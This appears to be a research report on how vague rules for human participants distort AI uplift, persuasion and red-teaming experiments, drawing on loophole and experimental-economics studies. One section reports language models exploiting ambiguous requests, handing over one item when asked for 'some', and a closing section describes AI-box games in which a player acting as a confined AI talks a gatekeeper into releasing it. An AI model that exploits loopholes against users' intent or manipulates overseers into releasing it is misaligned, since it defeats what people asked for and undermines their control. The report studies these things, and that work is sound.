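# Vague Rules for Human Participants in AI Capability Experiments

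## Participant rules in AI experiments and how they can be vague

A capability experiment measures what an AI system can do, or what people can do with its help. Many of these experiments need human participants to attack the model, argue with it, judge its answers, or do the same job without it for comparison. A participant rule is an instruction from the researchers that limits or requires some behavior from these people. For example, "Do not use AI" is a participant rule that is much harder to apply than it looks.

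Three kinds of study depend heavily on such rules. In red-teaming, testers such as security specialists or paid volunteers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and researchers record the weaknesses they find. In a persuasion experiment, people read text from an AI system or talk with it, and researchers measure how much their opinions or choices change. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with access to AI and without it (the control group), usually assigning people to the two groups at random.

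Persuasion experiments can be simple enough to need only short rules. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 US adults only had to read a mock page of search results on a health topic such as raw milk, with or without an AI-written summary, and fill in a questionnaire. On a six-point attitude scale, people who saw no summary averaged 3.43, those who saw a summary of the benefits averaged 3.81, and those who saw a summary of the harms averaged 3.05.

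Uplift studies usually require more of participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies, in fields from biosecurity to law. The studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Organizations define "uplift" differently. According to Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the think tank RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help given to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions. RAND's broad meaning is the useful one here, though the "gain" can be zero or negative.

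### Changing the rule changes the question

The result of an uplift study is a subtraction:

uplift = average score with AI access − average score under the control group's rules

A "do not use AI" rule affects the control group's score, which is subtracted from the chatbot group's score to calculate uplift. Suppose, hypothetically, that people with a chatbot score 70 on a task, people with an ordinary search engine that includes AI summaries score 60, and people with a search engine without those summaries score 45. The uplift is 10 or 25 points, depending on which search engine the researchers let the control group use. Both numbers are valid. The first is the gain from adding a chatbot to the web as it is now, and the second is the gain over a web without AI.

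A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and its definition must include how the study treats rule-breaking. An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group the researchers assigned them to, whatever they did. A per-protocol analysis compares only the people who followed the rules, so it requires knowing what counts as following them.

Studies differ in what they let the control group use. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described some studies that limit the control group to basic internet search and others that give it human experts or alternative software. One practitioner remarked that a control group always has some technology available, just as programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so the effect is "always relative to something". The same problem affects human baselines, which are measured levels of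 human performance that researchers compare with an AI system's. The meaning of "better than an expert" depends on whether the expert can use AI, but according to Kelly and colleagues, many capability thresholds now in use do not specify whether the humans in the baseline have AI help.

### What the rules govern

Participant rules fall into five groups. The instructions in this table are invented, but each is of a type that real studies need.

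| What the rule governs | An instruction of this type | What a participant might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "Keep talking to your partner for an hour." | Do one-word replies count as talking? |
| Tactics | "Persuade your partner by honest means." | May I hint at something false without stating it? |
| Tools | "Do not use AI." | Is a search engine AI? |
| Choice of tasks and effort | "Pick tasks from your normal work." | May I skip the ones I would hate to do unaided? |
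| Scope and success | "Get the model to give harmful advice." | Harmful to whom, and how complete must the advice be? |

Some rules restrict both the tools participants can use and the effort they must make. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study of how people reason about ethical problems, one group could use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but the researchers told them not to copy the output directly and to write the final answer in their own words. A participant who replaced every third word of a chatbot's answer would arguably be following the first instruction but not the second.

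### Four ways to be unclear

Most philosophers agree that borderline cases are what make a term vague, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, which contrasts vagueness with ambiguity. The distinction matters less to participants in an experiment, because either one can leave them unsure whether they may do something. This report therefore uses "vague" more broadly, for any rule that leaves it unclear whether some actions are allowed because it has borderline cases, has a double meaning, doesn't address those actions or conflicts with another rule.

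The standard example of borderline cases is an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park, which the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over in 1958. As Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. A car is in the core, but a child's bicycle is less clear. Under the rule "do not use AI", a chatbot is in the core and a grammar checker is in the penumbra. Students who drafted AI policies for their own design class, in *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), had the same problem. Two of them observed that even native English speakers use AI for grammar and spelling, which suggests that the line is unclear for everyone.

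A rule can also be ambiguous, which is a different fault from having an unclear boundary. "AI" can mean the whole technical field, including spam filters and spell-checkers, or it can mean the chatbots that most people now have in mind. "Use" can mean opening a program on purpose or merely benefiting from its output. A participant who notices this sees two fairly precise rules that both fit the wording.

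Rules can also be vague because they leave something out. In *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 US undergraduates about AI in their coursework. One said that pasting AI-written text into an essay was fine because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas. The syllabus didn't mention pasting, and the student took that as permission. Similarly, the rule "Do not use AI" doesn't state when it applies. It might cover the session, the evening before, or the whole month of the study.

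Rules can also conflict. If a control group is told both "do not use AI" and "you may use any website," the two instructions conflict when a website has AI built in. Legal systems can resolve some conflicts of this kind. In *Notes to Law and Language*, Endicott (2021) describes a legislature that creates a new crime without mentioning exceptions. If the country's general criminal law recognizes a defense of necessity, that defense still applies. Experiments rarely have general law to fall back on, so unless the researchers state which instruction takes priority, each participant decides.

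A US Supreme Court test from 1926 covers all four faults. Varat's *Vagueness*, an encyclopedia entry on constitutional law, quotes the test, under which a law is too vague if reasonably intelligent people "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application." Differing guesses are what harm an experiment. If half the control group guesses that search summaries are allowed and the other half guesses that they are not, the study has two control groups and the researchers can't tell who is in which.

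### Readings of "do not use AI"

A participant could do any of these six things under this instruction and then defend it. Not all of the examples come from recorded cases.

- Search with a search engine that shows AI summaries. The participant typed in a query, as people have done for decades, and the summary appeared unasked.
- Leave autocomplete on. It came with the phone or the code editor, it is older than chatbots, and nobody mentioned switching it off.
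- Translate the question. A participant who reads English slowly puts the task through a translation program and then does all the thinking unaided.
- Copy a forum answer that a chatbot wrote. The participant consulted a human forum and had no means of telling.
- Use AI at home. In a study that runs over several days, the rule might seem to apply only in the room where the researchers announced it.
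- Ask a friend, who asks a chatbot. The participant used a friend.

These arguments vary in strength. It is hard to blame a participant for using the forum answer, but relying on the friend is a fairly obvious evasion if the participant knows where the answers come from. The translation argument has some support from researchers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents, counted an answer as AI-assisted if a language model helped to write it, even if only by tidying the grammar. It excluded the use of a model to understand the questions. A participant could easily take the opposite view and feel guilty about the translation but not the grammar.

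The usual terms also don't fit the last few readings well. Contamination is the control group's use of AI help it was supposed to do without. Paskov and colleagues use the word only for direct access, and use "spillover" for AI's indirect influence through conversation or shared strategies. The friend and the forum answer look more like spillover, and an instruction about what a participant may "use" does not clearly cover them.

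Researchers have tried a range of wordings, and each closes some of these gaps:

- *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) had participants agree not to use "AI (e.g. ChatGPT, Claude, etc.)" on the open-ended questions. That gives examples but no definition, and all six readings survive it.
- The control condition in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* ruled out generative AI tools, search engines and help from other people during the task, which disposes of the search summary and the friend. Autocomplete and translation remain arguable.
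- In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essay writers could not use a language model, an AI assistant or the internet "while writing this essay". The forum goes too, then, but a friend in the room is still available, and so is anything the writer did beforehand.
- *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) has the broadest version, a ban on "external tools". It probably covers translation programs. It may also cover a paper dictionary, which nobody was worried about.

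Broader wording closes more loopholes, but it also forbids harmless actions and brings the control group closer to working in conditions that nobody meets in real life.

Some studies cannot ban AI outright because they supply it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) told participants to avoid external language models and use only the AI suggestions, if any, in the experiment's interface. The paper examined the participants who had pasted in text and judged it highly likely that outside models had written that text.

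### Loopholes, violations and honest mistakes

A violation is an action that breaks a rule on every reasonable reading. For example, opening ChatGPT and pasting in the task violates "do not use AI". A loophole is an action that fits the rule's wording on some defensible reading but defeats its purpose. For example, a control participant might search for the full text of each question so that the search engine writes out an answer. In the 1958 argument, Fuller insisted that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself, and without some idea of the rule's purpose nobody could tell a loophole from ordinary compliance.

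A rule can also prohibit behavior it was not meant to prevent. The students in *Participatory, not Punitive* first proposed that everyone in a class should use the same AI tool, so that richer students could not buy an advantage. One of them then noticed that a student who built their own tool would technically violate this policy.

An honest misunderstanding differs from both in what the participant believes. The person may have misread the rule, or may have understood it but not known that the tool they were using was AI. There is decent evidence for the second kind. In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, 387 of the 2,004 participants answered wrongly when asked whether their results page had contained an AI summary. The researchers attributed this partly to the small label and partly to people's unclear idea of what AI-written content is. These participants were not under any ban,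 so the figure does not measure rule-breaking. But if about a fifth of people cannot say whether they have just seen an AI summary, many participants told to avoid AI summaries will sincerely but wrongly report that they complied. Buschmann (2025), in *AIDetection*, similarly reports, without giving figures, that students in a university writing class often took the writing assistant Grammarly for a plain text editor and thought of Google's AI summaries as separate from ChatGPT.

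Kim and colleagues distinguish what the instructor intended, what the written policy states, what the student takes it to mean, what the student personally thinks is acceptable, and what the student does. These distinctions help locate what went wrong. Some of their students misremembered the policy or mixed up two courses. Others knew the policy but followed a rule of their own that they found more sensible. The study covered coursework, and its 20 interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but the same distinctions apply to experiments. If the written rule does not match what the researchers intended, the researchers are at fault. If a participant misunderstands the written rule, it may be nobody's fault. A participant who understands the rule and ignores it has committed a violation.

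Xu and Malkin asked 50 people to agree to complete a survey without AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with 8% of 50 people who were not asked to agree. The difference was not statistically significant. Their method relied on admissions and signs of copying and pasting, so a participant who read an AI summary and typed out the gist without admitting it would not have been flagged.

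### Who wants which reading

Some experiments are contests between two participants, for example one who tries to persuade and one who tries to resist. If one participant runs the other's messages through a translation program, the opponent has a strong incentive to insist that translation counts as AI.

Participants and experimenters can also want different things. Participants generally want to be paid, to do well and to finish, while experimenters want usable data and usually control the money. The essay writers in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* could lose their pay if the researchers found they had used the forbidden tools, whereas Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected them of breaking the rules. When pay is at risk, a participant who relied on autocomplete has a motive to argue that the ban doesn't cover it, or to keep quiet. Paskov and colleagues note that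 rewards for good performance imitate real-world motivation and may, for the same reason, tempt the control group to cheat.

The sponsor can have the largest stake in how a rule is read, even if it never meets a participant. In the invented scores, the strict reading of "do not use AI" yields 25 points of uplift and the lenient one yields 10. A company that sells the chatbot as a productivity tool would prefer the strict reading, while a company that wants to show that its model adds little to what a would-be criminal can already do would prefer the lenient one. Either could plausibly defend its choice. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to flag any support from AI companies whose products are being evaluated, because such sponsors may subtly influence the choice of tasks, the outcome measures and the reporting.

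Vague rules leave more to the adjudicator, the person or panel who decides what a rule means and whether somebody broke it. The adjudicator is often the experimenter, who also has a stake in the outcome. Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers define violations, with examples, before the study begins, and that suspected violations be reviewed blind, by someone who does not know which group the participant was in.

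## How people read and exploit unclear instructions

A participant who would gain from a lenient reading of "do not use AI" may never act on it. To exploit a rule, a person has to understand what the researchers wanted, want something else, notice a second reading that permits it, and prefer acting on that reading to obeying or refusing. Some participants fail at the first step because they misunderstand the instruction. Psychologists have studied how people come to exploit loopholes, mainly in families. Experimental economists have studied other reasons people don't do what instructions intend, usually with small sums of money at stake.

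### The steps to a loophole

*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) begins with a mother who tells her child that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The child piles the toys on the bed, which satisfies the wording of the request without tidying up or refusing. Bridgers et al. argue that children do this when their goals conflict with the parent's and they are under pressure to cooperate. The child would tidy up if there were no conflict, and would say no if there were no pressure.

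They also sketch how a listener might arrive at a loophole. In ordinary cooperation, the listener works out what the speaker probably meant and plans an action that achieves it. If the listener expects that action to turn out badly for them, they search the other things the words could mean, weighting each meaning by how useful it would be. The listener then acts as if the speaker had intended the most useful one. This was a proposal for future work and had not yet been tested. If it is right, people who exploit a rule have usually understood it, so they learn nothing new when its purpose is repeated, although repeating it makes a later claim of confusion harder to believe.

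The researchers surveyed 260 US parents about loophole use among 425 children aged 3 to 18. Parents said that 45% of the children currently used loopholes and another 15% used to. On average, the behavior began between ages five and six, peaked at seven or eight, and tapered off around nine or ten. Children who used loopholes did so every few days to every few weeks. One child, told to do some reading, read one sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on that couch, moved to the other couch.

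Parents' memories are imperfect evidence, and parents can mistake a child's confusion for deliberate use of a loophole. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think these were probably honest misunderstandings. A researcher who catches a control participant reading an AI summary may likewise mistake confusion about the rules for an attempt to get around them.

People may use loopholes rather than simply disobey because they expect less trouble. In a second study, 55 adults read short stories in which a child obeyed a parent, ignored the parent or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, they expected the loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than ignoring the parent, and to upset the parent less by a similar amount. They also expected the parent to find it funnier. A pilot with 20 children found the same order for trouble.

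The group's later article in *Child Development*, *Learning Loopholes*, reports four studies, including the parent survey, with 733 participants in total. In one study, children predicted that other children would be more likely to use a loophole when their goals conflicted with the adult's, which supports the first of the two conditions. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* describes two of the others. Among 108 children aged four to nine, the four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as disobedience, while those aged five to eight expected less. Another 140 children, aged five to nine, had to invent loopholes on the spot, and could do so reliably by age eight. Adult participants in an AI experiment have therefore had these skills since childhood.

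These studies compare loopholes with open defiance, but participants in experiments rarely defy instructions openly. A control participant who wants to use ChatGPT can do so secretly in another browser tab. People's leniency toward loopholes matters most when someone is likely to notice what the participant did, because the participant can admit to it and point to a defensible reading of the instructions.

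### When the discount disappears

Using a loophole does not always bring milder consequences than refusing. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories about other adults. Half read neutral stories. In one, a housemate tells a man not to bounce a ball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. The other half read stories involving a moral wrong. In one, a man takes a package from a neighbor's porch. When a friend tells him to put that package back, he does, then takes a different one.

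Participants rated the resulting trouble from 0 to 10. In the neutral stories, they expected the loophole to bring 1.14 points less trouble than refusal. In the moral stories, the gap was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Unlike in the neutral stories, participants also rated the loophole no funnier than either obeying or refusing.

In a second experiment, 150 people chose directly which response would cause more trouble. The published regression coefficients imply that they picked the loophole about 15% of the time in neutral stories and 32% of the time in moral ones. So a moral setting shrinks the loophole's advantage, but whether it removes it depends on how the researchers ask. Parece and colleagues don't claim to know why. They point out that even the excuses in the neutral stories don't "pass the giggle test", which counts against the obvious explanation that nobody could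 plausibly misunderstand a moral request.

This suggests that in AI experiments, it matters whether participants see a tool ban as a house rule or as a question of honesty. Someone who thinks of "do not use AI" as a technical setting may see using autocomplete as clever and harmless, while someone who has personally promised to work unaided may not. This is an extrapolation, however, because nobody in these two studies was under an experimenter's rules.

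### Language models can do it too

In some capability experiments, the AI system also has instructions to follow, and it may interpret them in the same way. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave language models a goal and then an ambiguous request that conflicted with it. In the simplest version, the model had to keep as many gold rings as possible but also comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. Giving several rings counted as compliance, giving none as refusal, and giving exactly one as exploiting the loophole.

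Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini-2.0-Flash also tended to hand over one. To check whether the models had misread the request, the researchers asked them separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one. All but the smallest models answered correctly every time. Bridgers and colleagues describe roughly the same pattern in people, who first work out the intended meaning and then disregard it.

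A harder test used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on which two conditions are grouped together. In a card game, a model could score more points by choosing whichever grouping suited its cards. Each case also appeared with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would get an average score. Claude-3.7-Sonnet exploited this ambiguity more than the other commercial models did, but far from every time. A parallel test with tax rules was less informative because many of the models predicted that the government would prefer the lower tax, so they had no conflict of goals to resolve.

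Llama and Gemini gave away one object whether they had 10 or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive. They also showed no consistent change when the request came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. People differ in this respect, since Bridgers and her collaborators had found that their use of loopholes depends on such relationships. Choi and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, in single exchanges and with a goal that the researchers supplied, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the results show that an ambiguous rule in an experiment can fail with the AI model as well as with the human participants.

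### Confusion that looks like a motive

In the cases so far, people understood the rules they exploited. Economists have spent decades studying cases where people misunderstand an instruction and the researcher mistakes the resulting behavior for a preference.

The main example is the public-goods game. In the version in Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), five players each receive 60 tokens. Each token a player keeps earns that player one cent, while each token given to the group earns half a cent for each of the five players, including the giver. Each player earns 150 cents if everyone gives everything, and 60 if everyone keeps everything. But whatever the others do, each token given away costs the giver half a cent, so a player who cares only about money should give nothing.

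In games where players choose how much to give, people give quite a lot. They might be kind, or they might not have understood the payoffs. The game alone can't separate these explanations, because a player earns the most by giving nothing, so any mistake a confused player makes looks like kindness.

Andreoni separated them by changing the pay. In the "Rank" condition, he paid players by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for first place down to 65 for last. Giving lowered a player's rank and gained the group nothing, so anyone who still gave had probably misunderstood. Since seeing a rank might also change behavior, a third condition showed players their rank but paid them as usual. He ran ten rounds with 40 people in each condition.

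| Condition | Average share of tokens given | Gave something in round 1 | Gave something in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | 44% | 80% | 55% |
| Regular pay, rank shown | 23% | 90% | 35% |
| Pay by rank | 13% | 65% | 7.5% |

From these figures Andreoni concluded that about half of the cooperation was kindness and half confusion. On average, confusion accounted for between 33% and 57% of cooperative choices, depending on how one classifies the players the design could not sort. Its share fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the tenth, and most AI experiments have only something like a first round.

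Paying by rank may itself have confused some players further. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban used a cleaner method, replacing the other players with computers. They told each participant about the replacement, announced the computers' contributions in advance and stressed that the participant's choice would not affect them. Contributing could therefore benefit no other person, except perhaps the experimenter. The 32 people who played with computers still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% for the 20 people who played with each other. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 54% as the share of contributions attributed to confusion.

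The two papers agree on the figure of about half but disagree about why giving declines over the rounds. Andreoni suspected that kind players give up when others don't reciprocate. Houser and Kurzban saw contributions fall from 46% to 14% with computer partners but only from 62% to 51% with human ones, and concluded that growing understanding could explain the whole decline. In a comment on that paper, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) put the share lower. They withheld information players needed to understand the game, and found that learning while confused accounted for 41% of the change in contributions. They regard this as a lower bound.

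Confusion can even produce apparent personality types. Researchers often sort players into selfish people and "conditional cooperators", who match what others give. *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016) reports that people divide into the same types when they play with computers. A sense of fairness probably doesn't explain why players would match a computer's contributions.

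The same difficulty arises when a control participant uses an AI search summary. The researcher sees the behavior but has to guess whether the participant was confused or cutting corners. These economists could do more than guess because they included a condition that ruled out one of the motives. Few AI experiments include a comparable condition.

### Clear to the author, unclear to the reader

Participants' mistakes are partly due to the instructions. In *Instructions* (2018), Freeman, Kimbrough and colleagues gave people a single decision that would reveal any mistake, and varied how they delivered and reinforced the instructions. Mistakes were common with plain, fairly standard instructions. Some combinations of reinforcement reduced them, but enough people still failed to maximize their earnings that Freeman and colleagues consider this a possibly important source of noise in experiments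 generally. They also reviewed the laboratory experiments published in six economics journals from 2011 to 2016. Researchers had delivered instructions in a wide variety of ways and reported their methods inconsistently, so readers often can't tell how the participants learned the rules.

Explaining a payment rule in more detail can make people's answers less truthful. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) studied a payment scheme that economists use to get honest probability estimates. In theory, participants have the best chance of winning a prize if they report exactly what they believe. When the researchers explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of reports were false even though participants knew the correct probability, and these reports tended toward the middle of the scale. People were more truthful when the researchers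 left out the quantitative details.

The participants had read an accurate explanation and tried to act on it, so they were not exactly careless, but they drew the wrong conclusion. A control participant could make a similar mistake after reading a page of definitions distinguishing generative AI from other software, and decide that translation is fine because the page mentions it somewhere. Precision helps only if participants understand it. This is a reason to avoid loading a rule with technical detail, but it doesn't justify leaving the rule vague.

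### Preferring not to know

Between confusion and deliberate exploitation lies a less comfortable category, in which people arrange not to find out what they ought to do.

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let one person choose between two payments for themselves and a stranger. When the options were $6 for the chooser and $1 for the stranger, or $5 each, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, choosers could still see their own payoffs of $6 and $5, but the stranger's were hidden. In half of the cases the stranger's payoffs were the same as before, and in the other half the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Choosers could click a button to find out which, free of charge, but 44% did not. When the payoffs matched the original game, only 38% chose the equal split.

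The groups were small (19 people in the first version and 32 in the second), but the main finding has held up. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled the later experiments of this kind in *Ignorance by Choice* and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

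A vague tool ban gives participants a similar choice. A participant who wonders whether the ban covers search summaries can ask the researcher, and usually the only risk is being told that it does. Someone who doesn't ask can keep using them with a fairly clear conscience. If no one asks, the researcher may conclude that the instructions were clear.

People also make more self-serving claims when the facts are uncertain. In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) asked participants to act as sellers of a used car whose true mileage was uncertain. The wider the range of plausible figures, the more favorable the mileage they claimed. Schweitzer and Hsee call this elastic justification, meaning that people bend a claim in their own favor as far as they can still justify it, and greater uncertainty lets them bend it further. This work has had much less follow-up than the wiggle-room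 experiments, but the idea fits vague rules well. "I only used AI a little" describes a quantity nobody has defined, so a participant who fills in a compliance questionnaire has about as much room to shade the answer as the car sellers with the widest range.

### Trying too hard to help

Participants can also err in the experimenter's favor. When an instruction is unclear, some people look for hints about what the study is for and do what they think the researchers want.

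In *Experimenter Demand Effects in Economic Experiments*, Zizzo (2010) distinguishes between social and purely cognitive demand effects. Social effects occur when participants feel pressure from an authority figure or want to please. Cognitive effects occur when participants aren't sure what the task is and use the wording, layout and choice of options to guess. Zizzo argues that demand effects do the most damage when the guess pushes behavior toward the researchers' hypothesis. A wrong or irrelevant guess may only add noise.

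The cognitive version gets stronger as rules get vaguer, because participants rely more on clues when the instructions leave more open. For example, a control participant might read on the consent form that the study is about "the benefits of AI assistance". The rule permits ordinary web searches, but the participant decides that the researchers want to see how people manage without modern technology, and avoids the web too. The control group's score falls and the measured uplift rises, although nobody has cheated or gained anything.

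De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured the size of these effects by creating them on purpose. Across 11 standard tasks, they told some participants which way the researchers expected them to behave and told others the reverse. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with a mild hint about expectations, and about 0.6 with an explicit request to do the researchers a favor by choosing more or less than they normally would.

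Most experiments hint at their purpose mildly if at all, so the first number is reassuring for them. The second is a reason for concern in studies where participants know the sponsor and what it hopes to find. For example, a red-teamer who works for the company whose model is under test may know much better than an anonymous online participant which answer would be welcome.

### A simple model of the decision

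The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A participant who has noticed a favorable reading of a rule takes it when

G > qF + m

G is what the participant gains from the favorable reading, such as time saved or a better chance of a bonus. q is the chance that somebody rejects that reading, and F is what the participant loses if that happens, including any pay the researchers withhold. m is the moral discomfort of acting on a reading the participant knows is unintended. G, F and m are in dollars, or whatever unit the participant cares about.

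Suppose that G = 20, q = 0.3, F = 40 and m = 5. The expected loss is 0.3 × 40 + 5 = 17, which is less than 20, so exploitation is worthwhile. Then the researchers write a clearer rule. An adjudicator becomes more likely to reject the participant's reading, so q rises to 0.7, and the participant finds it harder to feel innocent, so m rises to 12. The expected loss is now 0.7 × 40 + 12 = 40, so exploitation is no longer worthwhile, even though the gain and the penalty haven't changed.

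The loophole research fits this fairly directly. A defensible reading lowers both q and F compared with open refusal, just as adults expected less trouble for the child with the toys on the bed. The moral stories suggest that this reduction is smaller when the act itself seems wrong. Wiggle room lowers m, as when a participant avoids asking about the rule.

Good drafting also has a limit in this model, because someone has to notice what the participant did before anyone can reject the reading. So q is the chance of being noticed multiplied by the chance of rejection once noticed. In the first example, q = 0.3 could mean that the researchers notice half of all cases and reject 60% of those. Perfect wording would raise the 60% to 100%, but q would still be only 0.5. In an online study where the researchers notice one case in ten, q can't exceed 0.1 however well they write, so a participant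 who stands to lose 40 has an expected loss of at most 4. The participant will still exploit the rule unless m is at least 16.

The alternative is to raise the penalty. With q = 0.3 and m = 5, any F above 50 would make exploitation unprofitable. But a higher penalty also falls on people who honestly misread the rule, and it gives everyone a reason to hide what they did. Xu and Malkin instead paid every survey respondent regardless of suspected AI use. That sets the financial part of F to zero and leaves m as nearly the only deterrent, in exchange for franker answers.

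The model doesn't cover confused participants, because they don't know there is a decision to make. It also doesn't cover over-helpful participants, who may give up a permitted advantage for no benefit. Changing F has no effect on either group.

### From the laboratory to AI experiments

The mechanisms should carry over to uplift studies better than the numbers. Houser and Kurzban's 54% figure for confusion came from Arizona undergraduates playing for half a cent a token, so it gives no reason to expect confusion to explain the same share of odd behavior in an uplift study. The loophole studies are even less comparable, since they mostly asked people to predict how much trouble a character in a story would get into. Expecting little trouble is a reason to use a loophole, but it doesn't show that people would use one.

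The stakes also differ. Andreoni's players earned an average of $8.68 for about 50 minutes. A participant in a long study may have days of work and a performance bonus at risk, which raises both G and F. Paskov and colleagues worry that performance rewards tempt the control group to cheat, which is a concern about G. An anonymous online worker who will never meet the researchers has fewer social consequences to fear than a child facing a parent, while a contractor who hopes for more red-teaming work may have more.

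The participants also differ. Economists usually recruit students with no special talent for twisting instructions, while organizations that hire red-teamers want people who can find readings of a request that its author didn't foresee. Red-teamers probably sometimes apply that skill to their own rules as well as the model's.

Feedback may be the biggest difference. In a public-goods game, players see their earnings after each round, and confusion falls quickly as they learn what their choices cost them. A control participant who wrongly believes that search summaries are allowed gets no such feedback. The summaries keep appearing and the work keeps going well, so the misreading can last for the whole study.

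## Conversation rules in the AI-box experiments

An AI-box experiment is a text conversation between two people. One plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other plays the Gatekeeper, who can release it. The AI player tries to talk the Gatekeeper into doing so, and the Gatekeeper tries to hold out until time is up. Both players want to win, and over the years players on each side have found quite a few ways to read the rules in their own favor.

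Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, started the game to settle an argument. People kept telling him that programmers could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware and only talk to it. He answered that an AI smarter than any human would persuade them to let it out, and they said they could always refuse. So he offered to play the AI himself and pay the Gatekeeper if he failed. He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20, and both let him out.

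The players in those two games agreed only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, as a guide for later ones. He says he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games, and that he wished he had thought of its rules for the Gatekeeper earlier.

### What each clause closes

Two clauses restrict the AI player:

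- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything real. Otherwise the player could promise the Gatekeeper $100 for losing a $10 bet, or hire thugs. Offers within the story are fine, however extravagant.
- The Gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily. An AI player who tricks the Gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question has not won. Nor has one who gets the Gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

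The others mostly restrict the Gatekeeper:

- The Gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time. This stops people from winning by turning away from the screen and listening to classical music for two hours.
- The AI cannot lose before its time is up, unless the AI player concedes. Otherwise the Gatekeeper could declare that any plea for freedom will trigger the destruction of the hardware.
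- The Gatekeeper may not make demands that nobody could simulate. If the Gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here's a cure for cancer", and both must treat the cure as real. If the Gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can skip ahead a week.
- The Gatekeeper decides alone and has full authority to do so. This rules out sending the AI to argue with an imaginary committee, and it also rules out consulting real friends.
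- The AI player supplies the result of any test. A Gatekeeper can't announce that the cure killed all the patients, or that the AI's source code looks malicious.

Yudkowsky states the claim that each player's rules are meant to test. The AI player's rules test the claim that a superhuman AI "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and the Gatekeeper's rules test the claim that no such AI could persuade someone who had made up their mind. Stating these purposes helps players recognize a loophole, but it leaves several questions open.

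### How much the Gatekeeper must listen

The protocol requires the Gatekeeper to "remain engaged with the AI" but doesn't define engagement. It also lets the Gatekeeper drop out of character and resist by any means, including "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced". One forum user who heard about the 2002 games said they could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages.

Each side can find support in the text. Typing "No" is talking, and the rules explicitly allow a simple refusal. But the ban on classical music makes little sense if the Gatekeeper may read the news instead. The choice of reading also determines whether the game tests if arguments work on an attentive Gatekeeper or if the AI player can get an inattentive one to pay attention at all.

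In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage interpreted the original rules as allowing the gatekeeper to reply "k" to everything, but thought this violated the spirit of the experiment. Tuxedage's own rules forbid it, along with checking Facebook, chatting elsewhere and other multitasking. In the comments, one reader objected that a real gatekeeping procedure would make things harder for the AI, not easier. Another replied that nobody would build an AI in order to ignore it. A third thought that requiring the gatekeeper to consider every statement would produce more rules-lawyering than it was worth.

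The new rules favored the AI player. Tuxedage said they helped the AI slightly by removing the worst Gatekeeper techniques, but thought the win against a Gatekeeper called SoundLogic would have been possible without them. SoundLogic agreed that the changes made no real difference. These are the opinions of only the game's two players.

The revision also required the Gatekeeper, but not the AI player, to stay engaged. A later reader pointed out that the AI player could therefore reply at random intervals until the Gatekeeper gave up from boredom. The original protocol has a related imbalance, because the AI player can concede at any time but the Gatekeeper cannot leave early. A formal study would have to give the Gatekeeper a way to leave.

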